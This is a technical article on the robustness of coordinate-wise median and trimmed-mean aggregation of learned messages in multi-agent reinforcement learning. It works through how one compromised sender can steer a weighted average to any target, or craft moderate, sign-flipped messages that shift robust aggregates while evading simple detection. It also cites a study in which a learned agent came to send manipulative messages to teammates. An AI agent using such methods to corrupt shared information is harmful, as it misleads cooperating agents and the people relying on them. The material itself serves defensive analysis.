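# How the Error of Coordinate-Wise Medians and Trimmed Means Depends on the Dimension of Learned Messages

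## Learned messages, compromised senders and robust averages

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once (simulated cars, robots, units in a video game) by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. In the cooperative version, the team shares one reward. Each agent usually sees only part of its surroundings, so a team does better when its members can share information. Since about 2016, researchers have used deep neural networks to let agents learn what to put in their messages as well as how to act. A learned message is a vector of d numbers, called coordinates, that one agent's network outputs and another's takes as input.

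A receiver typically gets several messages and often averages them, but an attacker who controls one sender can move the average arbitrarily far with a single bad vector. Robust statistics offers two simple defenses: take the median of each coordinate, or drop the extreme values in each coordinate and average the rest. Both work well for single numbers, but their use on long vectors is more controversial. On one view, the small errors left in each coordinate add up as the dimension d grows, and rules that examine whole vectors, such as spectral filtering, do better. However, the theory behind those rules mostly concerns large samples, and a small team supplies only a handful of messages.

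### How agents learn what to send

*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) describes communication between agents in four steps. An encoder turns an agent's observation into a message. The agent sends the message to the teammates it can reach. Each receiver combines the messages that arrive into a vector, which goes into the network that picks the receiver's next action. Designers can fix any of these steps by hand, but they often train all four end to end.

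*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced DIAL, a method for training agents to learn their own messages. During training, DIAL connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input, so that the two networks form one larger network. When the receiver's choice turns out badly, backpropagation (the standard procedure for calculating how each quantity in a network should change to reduce the error) runs back through the receiver and across the channel into the sender. The sender thus gets a correction for every number in its message, without anyone deciding what those numbers should stand for. After training, each agent runs separately and only the messages pass between them. Newer systems keep this scheme. In *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for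 example, the sender gets corrections both from the networks that choose the receivers' actions and from the "critic" networks that estimate future reward.

DIAL reduced its messages to discrete symbols after training. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, kept them continuous. In their system, CommNet, an agent shares its hidden state h, the vector of internal activations in its network, and with J agents the receiver j gets the plain average of its teammates' vectors:

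c_j = (sum of h_k over all teammates k ≠ j) / (J − 1)

On a simulated traffic junction, where each car sees only the squares around it, the best version of CommNet had a collision in 1.6% of runs, compared with 9.4% for the same kind of network without communication. Because hidden states serve as messages, the message size is the width of the hidden layer, as *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) notes. Sukhbaatar's team used messages of 50 numbers at the junction and 128 in a simpler lever-pulling game.

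*A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) sorts 32 methods by how receivers combine messages. Eight concatenate the messages, which keeps all the information but lengthens the receiver's input with every extra teammate. Four weight the messages equally, by averaging or adding them. The other twenty weight them unequally, often through attention. In *TarMAC* (2018), for example, the receiver scores each message for relevance and takes a weighted average. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026), plain averaging matched attention in two of three StarCraft battle scenarios, provided the agents had enough rounds to pass messages on, but did worse than attention in the hardest.

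### What one bad sender can do

A receiver gets n messages, of which f may be adversarial, so the corrupted fraction is ε = f/n. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) let the attacker rewrite fewer than half of the messages in any way, and the receiver does not know which ones. In their example, an agent steers by the average of the GPS coordinates its teammates send, and an attacker learns to send extreme coordinates.

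Corrupted messages may also come from a member of the team. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) studies compromised agents that otherwise act normally and corrupt only their messages, which makes them hard to find. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooperative team and then replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own results. That agent learned to send manipulative messages and outperformed the others, although it was not rewarded for harming them. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) confirms that learned messages remain vulnerable to tampering. It distinguishes altering a genuine message from injecting a false one, though both have the same effect on a receiver that combines n vectors.

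Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved how little an average can withstand. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for a participant that may behave in any way whatever.) They had in mind a server that pools training updates from many worker machines, but the proof holds for vectors of any origin. Suppose the receiver computes a weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ in which no weight is zero, and the attacker, who supplies Vₙ, wants the result to be some vector U. The attacker sends

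Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the sum comes out as exactly U. Hitting U precisely requires knowledge of the other messages; merely pushing the result far away does not. Attention of the TarMAC kind gives no protection, since the sender attaches a separate short "key" from which the receiver computes the weight. An attacker who leaves the key alone keeps a fixed, positive weight and can solve the same equation for the rest of the message.

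Most defences designed for such teams work on the messages or the training. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) lists systems that detect and restore suspect messages, base actions on many different subsets of the messages, or train against simulated attackers. It notes that these typically add communication stages and overhead. Changing how the messages are averaged is much simpler.

### The median and the trimmed mean by hand

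Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, give the standard definitions. The coordinate-wise median of n vectors is the vector whose k-th coordinate is the ordinary median of their k-th coordinates. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the k-th coordinates for each k, removes a chosen fraction β from each end, and averages the rest. Both rules are coordinate-wise because they process each coordinate without reference to the others.

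Take five messages of two numbers each, the last of them corrupted.

| Message | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E (corrupted) | 100 | −50 |

The four honest messages average (2.5, 4). The plain average of all five is (22, −6.8), about 22 units away. According to Blanchard's formula, the attacker could have moved the average to (50, 50) by sending (240, 234).

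The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each sorted column. The first column is 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 and the second is −50, 2, 3, 5, 6, so the median is (3, 3), which lies 1.12 from the honest average. Its first number comes from C and its second from D, so nobody sent this vector. The trimmed mean with β = 1/5 drops the smallest and largest values from each column and averages the rest. The first column leaves 2, 3 and 4, with mean 3, and the second leaves 2, 3 and 5, with mean 3.33. The trimmed mean, (3, 3.33), lies 0.83 from the honest average.

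Replacing E with (1,000,000, −1,000,000) changes neither answer, but E still influences both. Depending on where its values fall in the order, E can put the median anywhere between 2 and 3 in the first column and anywhere between 3 and 5 in the second. The honest average is the midpoint of each range, so both ends are equally far from it, and the message above pushes each column's median to one end. A longer message gives the attacker one such choice per coordinate.

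### Why a finite error can still be large

The usual measure of a rule's resistance is its breakdown point. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the smallest corrupted fraction of the inputs that can push the output to infinity. The paper applies it to networks that average the vectors of neighbouring points in a graph, which is close to what a message receiver does. One bad vector can push an average to infinity, however many inputs there are. The median breaks only when there are at least as many bad values as good ones, so its breakdown point is 1/2, the highest the definition allows for a sensible rule. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end survives one bad message but not two.

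A designer can learn from the breakdown point only whether the damage has a limit. If every honest number in the table is multiplied by 1,000, the median's breakdown point is still 1/2, but its error grows from 1.12 to about 1,118. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that ignores all messages and always returns zero, which is useless even though no attacker can influence it.

The measure also doesn't depend on the number of coordinates in a message. The rules work on each coordinate separately, so Chen and colleagues could analyze a single coordinate, and the result is the same for messages of two numbers or two thousand. The Euclidean distance between two vectors, however, depends on all the coordinates together, so an error of 0.5 in each of 64 coordinates gives a distance of 4.

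### Variance in more than one direction

The size of the error depends on how widely the honest messages scatter, and there is more than one way to measure the scatter of vectors. For example, if the messages (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally likely, their mean is (0, 0) and each coordinate has variance (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. The two coordinates also tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance measures this tendency, and here it is the average product of the two coordinates, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. The covariance matrix is a square table with the variances, 5 and 5, on the diagonal and the covariance, 4, in the other two cells.

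The total variance is the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries (the trace), here 10. It equals the average squared distance of a message from the mean. The largest directional variance is the variance along the line on which the messages spread most. Here that line passes through (3, 3) and (−3, −3), and the variance along it is 9. The variance at right angles to it is 1. These two variances are the eigenvalues of the matrix. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest directional variance, 10/9 or about 1.1, so the messages vary mostly in one direction. If they had spread equally in all directions, with the same variance of 5 in each coordinate, the largest directional variance would have been 5 and the effective rank 2. The effective rank therefore cannot be determined from the coordinate variances alone.

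"Bounded variance" may refer to either quantity. Yin and colleagues define the variance of a vector as the total. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) instead bounds the largest directional variance, and notes that the total can be d times as large. A guarantee that appears not to depend on d under one definition may therefore depend on it under the other.

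Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the four messages above to (4.24, 0), (−4.24, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41), possibly with signs swapped. The coordinate variances change from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1, but the total variance and the largest directional variance stay the same. A rule is rotation-equivariant if rotating its inputs rotates its output in the same way. The plain average has this property, but the coordinate-wise median generally does not. For example, rotating the five messages in the table by 45 degrees, taking the median of each new coordinate and rotating the result back gives (3.5, 4.5) instead of (3, 3).

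### Two things a receiver might want to know

So far, error has meant distance from the average of the honest messages actually sent. Statisticians usually treat the honest vectors as random draws from a distribution and try to estimate that distribution's mean, a problem surveyed in Kamath (2025), *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. Even with no attacker, the average of n draws is at a distance of order √(d/n) from that mean when the variance is 1 in every direction, and no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The distance between the honest average and the distribution's mean is called the sampling error.

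The first target often makes more sense for a team. CommNet's receivers learn to act on the average of the vectors they receive, and those vectors are reports from different places, not repeated measurements of one quantity. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) includes a task in which one of five agents knows a secret and the other four must learn it from that agent's messages. The informative message then differs from the rest. It contributes to the honest average, but a rule that treats unusual values as suspect could discard it.

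The second target is still useful, for instance when teammates all make noisy estimates of the same thing. Measuring error against it also makes robust rules look more alike, because every rule's error includes sampling error even without an attack.

### Eight messages of 64 numbers

The running example is a receiver with n = 8 incoming messages of d = 64 numbers each, of which f = 1 is adversarial, so ε = 0.125. These sizes are realistic, since Vijay and colleagues used CommNet messages of 64 numbers in teams of two to ten agents. The seven honest messages are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The total variance is therefore 64, the largest directional variance is 1, and the effective rank is 64, the highest possible. With eight values in each coordinate, the median is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth smallest, and a trimmed mean that drops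 one value from each end averages the middle six.

A typical honest message lies about √64 = 8 from the distribution's mean, and the average of the seven honest messages lies about √(64/7) = 3.02 from it. A perfect rule that spots the bad message and averages the rest therefore has an error of zero measured against the honest average, but 3.02 measured against the distribution's mean. Adding an error of 1 at right angles to the sampling error raises the error against the honest average from 0 to 1. The error against the distribution's mean rises only from 3.02 to 3.18, which would be easy to overlook in an experiment.

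An adversarial message need not have an unusual length, either. If it also lies 8 from the mean, in a direction the attacker chooses, it shifts the plain average by about 1. Yin and colleagues warn that such moderate values are hard to detect and can still do significant harm.

The normal distribution is an idealisation, which Kamath also uses because it is easy to analyse. It treats every axis alike, but trained networks may well give some axes a special role. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted the communication vectors from their traffic junction task, most were close to zero and the rest fell into distinct clusters. Real teammates also react to the same events, so their messages are unlikely to be independent. Clustering and shared causes would tend to concentrate the variance in fewer directions, leaving the effective rank below 64, perhaps far below.

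## The view that the error grows with the square root of the dimension

Researchers in high-dimensional robust statistics tend to think the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean work poorly on long vectors. One corrupted message can shift either rule's output only slightly in each coordinate, but it can shift all d coordinates at once. By Pythagoras' theorem, d equal perpendicular shifts combine into a shift √d times as long.

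### The error in a single coordinate

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) traces the model behind most of this work to Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. A fraction 1 − ε of the values are honest, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and an adversary chooses the rest. To push the median up, the adversary places all the corrupted values far to the right. The half of all values below the median are then all honest. Since honest values make up only 1 − ε of the total, the median moves to the point with a fraction 1/(2(1 − ε)) of the honest values below it. For ε = 0.125, that fraction is 4/7, which puts the median 0.18σ above the honest mean.

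For small ε this shift is about 1.25εσ. The University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) proves an upper limit of about √(2π)εσ, or 2.5εσ, for large samples. The adversary can reach that limit only if it can delete low honest values as well as add high ones.

No estimator can achieve an error below a constant times ε. The University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) shows this with two normal distributions whose means are εσ apart. The distributions differ in only 0.4ε of their probability, so an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can hide the difference, and then no amount of data reveals which one is real.

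The limit is worse if the receiver knows only that the honest values have a bounded variance. The same lecture compares a distribution in which every value is 0 with one in which a value is 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The second has mean √ε and variance just below 1. Suppose a fraction ε of the incoming values equal 1/√ε. They may be genuine, and the mean √ε, or an adversary may have added them to a distribution whose mean is 0. Any estimate is off by at least √ε/2 in one of the two cases. With ε = 0.125, the nonzero values are 2.83 and the two possible means are 0.35 apart.

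A trimmed mean achieves an error of this order. Chebyshev's inequality limits how many honest values can lie more than a few multiples of σ/√ε from the mean, so any corrupted value that remains after trimming must lie within that range. A fraction ε of the values, each displaced by about σ/√ε, moves the average by about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε.

The median has no such guarantee. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* explains that the median estimates the mean well only when the mean and median of the honest distribution are equal, as they are for symmetric distributions. If three quarters of the honest values are 0 and one quarter are 1, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.25, even without an adversary.

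### Adding up the coordinates

If a rule's output is off by at most δ in every coordinate, the squared distance is at most dδ², so the distance is at most δ√d. An adversary can reach this upper limit because a corrupted message has an entry in every coordinate. An adversary who controls one message in eight controls one value in eight in each of the 64 columns, and can use those values in one column without giving up any influence in the others. If the adversary had to choose which coordinates to attack, the limit would be far too high. A δ of order ε therefore gives an error of order ε√d, and a δ of order √ε gives an error of order √(εd).

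In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) report that most natural extensions of the median to vectors have a worst-case error of order ε√d, even with unlimited data. They contrast this with the smallest error any estimator can achieve. The table leaves out constant factors and assumes large samples.

| What the receiver assumes about honest messages | Best possible error, one number | Coordinate-wise rule, d numbers | Best possible error, d numbers |
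|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 in every direction | ε | ε√d | ε |
| Largest directional variance at most 1 | √ε | √(εd) | √ε |

The error in the last column does not depend on d, which is the main reason for calling √d a penalty. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that such an error is possible for normal data. The Tukey median, for instance, achieves it by choosing a point that lies deep among the data in every direction, not only along the coordinate axes. However, computing the Tukey median exactly is infeasible for long vectors.

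The bounded-variance row can apply even without an attack. Suppose each coordinate of an honest message is independently 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. With d = 64 and ε = 0.125, a typical message has eight entries of 2.83 and 56 zeros. The mean of the distribution is 0.35 in every coordinate, so its length is √(εd) = 2.83. Given many such messages, the coordinate-wise median is zero everywhere, so its error equals the full length of the mean. A trimmed mean that drops the top eighth of each column also loses nearly all of the large entries. Similar errors might occur with learned messages that are mostly near zero, like those Sukhbaatar's team plotted.

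### What one message in eight can do

Suppose the adversary in the running example puts a very large positive number in every coordinate. Sorting each column then puts the corrupted value last, after the seven honest ones.

The median is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth smallest values. The fourth smallest of the seven honest values is their median, which is 0 on average, and the fifth is 0.353 on average. The expected shift is 0.353/2 = 0.176 per coordinate, close to the 0.18 that the large-sample formula gives. Over 64 coordinates, the total shift is 0.176 × √64 = 1.41.

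In each column, the trimmed mean drops the corrupted value at the top and an honest value at the bottom, then averages the other six. The smallest of seven honest values is −1.352 on average, and all seven add up to 0 on average. The remaining six therefore add up to 1.352 on average, and their mean is 1.352/6 = 0.225. Over 64 coordinates the shift is 0.225 × √64 = 1.80. The entire shift comes from dropping the honest values, since the corrupted value is removed in every column.

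| Coordinates d | Shift of the median | Shift of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 1.80 |
| 1,024 | 5.64 | 7.21 |

Making the message 16 times longer makes the shift four times larger. These figures are averages over many sets of honest messages, and they measure only the systematic part of the error. On a single set, the trimmed mean typically lies 1.92 from the honest average and the median 2.24, so the median is farther away even though its shift is smaller. Most of the median's distance would be there without the adversary, since the median of the seven honest messages alone lies about 2.08 from their average.

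The argument also depends on measuring error by Euclidean distance. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the coordinate-wise median does perfectly well if the aim is only to keep the error small in each coordinate. The right measure depends on what the receiver does with the vector. For example, a unit in the receiver's network might compute a weighted sum of the 64 coordinates, with weights whose squares add up to 1. If all the weight is on one coordinate, the attack on the median changes the sum by 0.18 on average. If the weights are spread evenly, each is 1/8 or −1/8, and an adversary who matches their signs changes the sum by 64 × 0.176/8 = 1.41. The √d growth therefore matters much more when the network combines many small differences than when it reads a few coordinates separately.

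### A message that does not stand out

The adversary doesn't need large numbers. Suppose the corrupted message is 1 in every coordinate. About 32% of honest values are more than 1 away from the mean, so no single entry looks odd. The corrupted message has length 8, like a typical honest message.

This message shifts the median by about 1.3 on average, close to the maximum of 1.41. A corrupted value has its full effect on the median once it exceeds the fifth smallest honest value, and a value of 1 does so in about nine columns out of ten. The trimmed mean shifts by about 1.2. The plain average shifts by exactly 1/8 in each coordinate, or 1.0 in total, so both robust rules have a slightly larger systematic error than the plain average against this message. They do protect against larger messages. Entries of 100 would shift the plain average by 100, while the shifts of the median and the trimmed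 mean stop at 1.41 and 1.80.

Discarding messages that are too far from the center does not help either. University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) considers a rule that throws out every vector beyond some distance from the center and averages the rest. Honest vectors lie about √d from the center, so the cut-off cannot be much lower than that. An adversary can then place a fraction ε of the vectors at distance √d, all in the same direction, and move the average by ε√d.

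A coordinate-wise rule cannot use the fact that all 64 small shifts come from one sender, because its output does not depend on who sent which value. Shuffling the eight values in each column among the senders, with a separate shuffle for each column, would leave every column's median and trimmed mean unchanged. But it would scatter the 64 corrupted values over all eight messages, about eight in each, and no sender would look any worse than the others.

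A receiver could easily detect this pattern by adding up the 64 coordinates of each message. The total for an honest message has mean 0 and standard deviation 8, while the total for the corrupted message is 64, eight standard deviations from the mean. However, the adversary can flip the sign of any coordinate without reducing the size of the median's shift, and a simple total would then not reveal the corruption. The receiver would need to know which of the 2⁶⁴ sign patterns to check.

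Diakonikolas and Kane argue that the receiver doesn't have to identify every outlier, because corrupted vectors that point in random directions mostly cancel out. The ones that matter pull in roughly the same direction. Their argument concerns large samples in which the adversary controls many vectors. When only one message is corrupted, the only agreement is among the coordinates of that message, and it is much less clear that a receiver with eight messages could detect it.

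### "Weak" and "strong" rules

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, use this argument to classify rules. They call a rule weak if its worst-case bias is of order √(εd) times the square root of the largest directional variance, and strong if the factor is only √ε. The weak rules include the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the inputs). The strong rules include spectral filtering, two other polynomial-time algorithms and the Tukey median. Strong rules take more computation. The paper's estimates are roughly nd steps for the weak rules and roughly εnd³ for filtering.

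For a network update with a million numbers, √d is 1,000, and Choudhary and colleagues reasonably call a guarantee with that factor vacuous. For 64 numbers, the factor is 8. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms, so a ratio of 8 between two bounds doesn't mean one rule's error is eight times the other's.

Both groups of bounds assume that ε is below 1/2 and that the largest directional variance is finite. The strong rules also need a reasonable estimate of that variance in advance, which they use to detect when the data vary too much. Choudhary and colleagues suggest measuring it on a small clean sample. The median doesn't need this estimate, but its bound requires an assumption about symmetry or skewness as well as variance, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from the mean even when ε is zero.

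A better proof could not remove the √d from the weak rules' upper bounds, because their lower bound is of the same order. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, cite the result that all three rules have a worst-case error of at least a constant times √(εd) under the bounded-variance assumption.

Simulations show the same growth. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018) mixed samples from a normal distribution with noise from another distribution and increased the dimension. The error of every earlier approach they tried grew as a power of the dimension, while the error of their own filtering method stayed almost the same as the error from random sampling alone. They tested up to hundreds of dimensions, so the effect isn't confined to vectors with millions of entries.

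### The original analysis for distributed learning

Yin and colleagues studied the coordinate-wise rules with n worker machines that hold N data points each. Every worker averages the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the model) over its own data and sends the result to a server, which takes the median or trimmed mean. In the summary of their results, they give the median's error as order ε/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N. They say that this expression leaves out the dimension d, and that their results' dependence on d may not be optimal.

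In the full theorem for the median, the error is of order

V × (ε/√N + √(d·log(…)/(nN)) + S/N)

where V² is a bound on the total variance of a single data point's gradient and S is a bound on the skewness of its coordinates. If the gradient has variance 1 in every direction, V is √d, and the first term becomes ε√d/√N. This is the ε√d from the Pythagoras argument, divided by √N because each worker has averaged N data points. In a linear regression example that Yin and colleagues work out, V likewise grows as √d.

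The averaging also explains why the first term contains ε rather than √ε even though the theorem does not assume normal data. An average of many independent data points is close to normally distributed, and the S/N term accounts for the remaining lopsidedness.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) restates these bounds with d shown explicitly and lists them alongside a bound for iterative filtering, a form of spectral filtering. Logarithmic factors are omitted here.

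| Rule | Part of the error due to the adversary | Other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d/√N | d/√(nN) + √d/N |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | εd/√N | d/√(nN) |
| Iterative filtering | √ε/√N | √d/√(nN) |

The bound for the trimmed mean contains a factor of d, whereas the Pythagorean theorem gives √d. The difference probably comes from the method of proof rather than a worse attack. The adversary can react to earlier rounds during training, so the bound must hold for every possible setting of the model's parameters at once. For a fixed set of messages, as in the running example, the trimmed mean's shift grows exactly as √d.

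The median has the better bound for short vectors, since ε is smaller than √ε, and filtering has the better bound for long ones. If the constants were equal, the adversary's contribution to the error bound would be ε√d for the median and √ε for filtering, and these would be equal at d = 1/ε. With one bad message in eight, that would be at eight coordinates, well below 64.

These theorems do not carry over directly to a team of agents, though. A learned message is the output of a network and not an average over many data points, so N is effectively 1 and the skewness term no longer shrinks. The theorem for the median also requires that

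ε + √(d·log(…)/(n(1 − ε))) + 0.47·S/√N

stay below 1/2. With eight messages of 64 numbers, d/(n(1 − ε)) is 64/7, and its square root is already 3.02 before the logarithm comes in. The condition therefore fails for any realistic value of the logarithm, and the theorem has nothing to say about a team this small. The shifts of 1.41 and 1.80 do not rely on it, because they come directly from the expected order of seven normal values.

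Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra √d in Yin's rates to the aggregation rules. But for a given total variance V², the adversary's term in the median's bound is Vε/√N, with no separate factor of √d.

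## The view that coordinate-wise rules have no dimension penalty

If the √d in the median's bound disappears once the total variance is fixed, the coordinate-wise rule may not be its cause. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) take this position in *Fixing by Mixing*, where they describe their analysis of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean as "eliminating the dependence on dimension". Their theorem doesn't contradict the lower bounds of order √(εd) from robust statistics, because the two results compare the same error with different measures of how widely the honest messages scatter.

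### Error relative to the total variance

Take any n vectors, let S be any n − f of them, and let x̄ be the average of the vectors in S. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every choice of vectors and every choice of S,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the vectors in S)

The double bars denote Euclidean length. The inequality has to hold for every possible set of n − f honest messages, because the receiver cannot identify the honest ones. The average on the right is the total variance of the honest messages actually sent, measured around their own average. The robustness coefficient κ may depend on n and f but not on the messages.

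This definition does not require the honest messages to be independent, normal or symmetric, and it only requires f to be less than n/2. It therefore applies to a team of eight, for which the theorem of Yin and colleagues gives no guarantee.

A coefficient of 1 means the output is no farther from the honest average than a typical honest message is. In the running example, the seven honest messages have a total variance of about 64 × 6/7 = 54.9 around their average, so a typical message is about √54.9 = 7.4 away from it.

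### Why one coordinate is enough

Allouah and colleagues prove that if a coordinate-wise rule is (f, κ)-robust for single numbers, it is (f, κ)-robust for vectors of any length, with the same κ.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the error is the sum of the squared errors in the d coordinates. In each coordinate, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest values in that coordinate. The coordinate variances add up to the total variance, so the squared length of the error is at most κ times the total variance.

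The five-message table from earlier illustrates the lemma. The honest values have variance 1.25 in the first column and 2.5 in the second. The median's squared errors are 0.25 and 1, or 0.2 and 0.4 times the variances. For the whole vector, the ratio is 1.25/3.75 = 0.33. This is a weighted average of the column ratios, so it can't exceed the largest of them, however many columns there are.

The argument for the √d penalty uses Pythagoras' theorem in the same way to add up the errors over the coordinates. It differs only in comparing the total with the variance in a single direction, while the lemma compares it with the sum of the variances over all coordinates.

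### The coefficients of four rules

*Fixing by Mixing* also covers two rules that work on whole vectors. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the inputs. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the received messages. The version analyzed here picks the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f nearest neighbors, counting itself as one of them.

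The proof for the geometric median is short. Let D be its distance from the honest average, and let rᵢ be the distance of message i from that average. By the triangle inequality, the geometric median is at least D − rᵢ from each honest message and at least rᵢ − D from each corrupted one. Its total distance to all the messages is therefore at least

(n − 2f)D + (sum of corrupted rᵢ) − (sum of honest rᵢ)

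The geometric median minimizes the total distance, so this can't exceed the total distance from the honest average, which is the sum of all the rᵢ. The corrupted terms cancel, leaving D ≤ 2/(n − 2f) × (sum of honest rᵢ). Squaring this gives κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))². For single numbers the geometric median is the ordinary median, so by the lemma the coordinate-wise median has the same coefficient.

The last column of the table is √(54.9κ), the largest error each coefficient allows in the running example.

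| Rule | κ | κ for n = 8, f = 1 | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 1.17 | 8.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.44 | 17.3 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.44 | 17.3 |
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 7.00 | 19.6 |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.17 | 3.0 |

The lower limit comes from an ambiguity that no rule can resolve. Suppose seven messages are 0 and one is 1. If the seven zeros are the honest messages, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. If instead the 1 is honest and one of the zeros is corrupted, the honest average is 1/7 and the honest variance is 6/49, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/49, which is one sixth of the variance. The same problem arises when only one agent on a team knows something, because the receiver cannot tell that agent's message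 from a corrupted one.

The allowed errors in the table are much larger than the typical errors of the trimmed mean and median under the large-number attack, which are 1.92 and 2.24. This is partly because the general proofs give loose bounds, and tighter bounds are possible for eight messages.

If we measure each column from its honest average, the seven honest values add up to 0. The trimmed mean's output is then off by at most m/6 wherever the corrupted value falls, where m is the largest distance of an honest value from that average. If one honest value is m away, the other six must balance it, so the variance is at least m²/6. The squared error is at most m²/36, and therefore at most one sixth of the variance. The trimmed mean's true κ for n = 8 and f = 1 is thus 1/6, which is the lower limit for any rule. Its error in the running example can't exceed about 3.0, whatever the adversary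 sends.

The median's true coefficient is 3/4, which allows an error of 6.4. The worst case has three honest values at −1 and four at 1, with the corrupted value also at 1. The median is then 1, while the honest average is 1/7. Allouah and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that κ is at least 1/3 for the median, the geometric median and Krum, no matter how small the corrupted fraction is. The trimmed mean's κ shrinks roughly in proportion to f/n. They differ because the median of lopsided data is far from the mean even without an adversary.

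Krum has another disadvantage in this setting because it returns a single message. Its κ is at least 1 if all seven honest messages are equally far from their average and from one another, as independent messages of 64 numbers nearly are.

To improve the weaker rules, *Fixing by Mixing* proposes replacing each message with the average of its n − f nearest neighbors before aggregating, which gives a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1). With one adversary among 100 messages, the median's guarantee improves from 4.08 to 0.41. With one among eight, it worsens from 5.44 to 7.37, so the theory does not support using this method for a small team.

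### Where the dimension went

None of these coefficients contains d, but the total variance usually grows with d. It is 64 in the running example and would be 1,024 with 1,024 coordinates, so the error can still grow as √d even when κ is fixed. The median shifts by 1.41 at d = 64 and by 5.64 at d = 1,024, which in both cases is 0.18 times the square root of the total variance.

The dimension returns to the coefficient under a stricter definition from some of the same researchers. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, require that

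‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ′ × (largest directional variance of the vectors in S)

The total variance is the sum of the variances along d perpendicular directions, none of which exceeds the largest. It is therefore at most d times the largest directional variance, and any rule that satisfies the first definition with κ satisfies the second with κ′ ≤ dκ. Taking square roots, the error can be up to √d times larger relative to the square root of the largest directional variance. (Seven messages vary in at most six directions around their own average, so in a small team this factor is limited by the size of the team as well as by d.)

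The researchers changed the definition because each worker in their system protects its data by adding independent noise of the same variance to every coordinate of its update. The noise adds a fixed amount of variance in any one direction but d times that amount in total, so a guarantee based on total variance would get worse with every added coordinate. They show that a rule that searches through subsets of the messages avoids this, but it requires a lot of computation.

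Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) prove in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* that a version of spectral filtering satisfies the stricter definition with a coefficient of 6f/(n − f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))². This simplifies to 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², the same coefficient the table gives for the trimmed mean, which is 1.17 for eight messages. The filter's guarantee multiplies this coefficient by the largest directional variance, while the trimmed mean's multiplies it by the total variance.

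### Three directions or sixty-four

The ratio between the two variances is the effective rank, r. For a given set of honest messages, the first definition gives

squared error ≤ κ × r × (largest directional variance)

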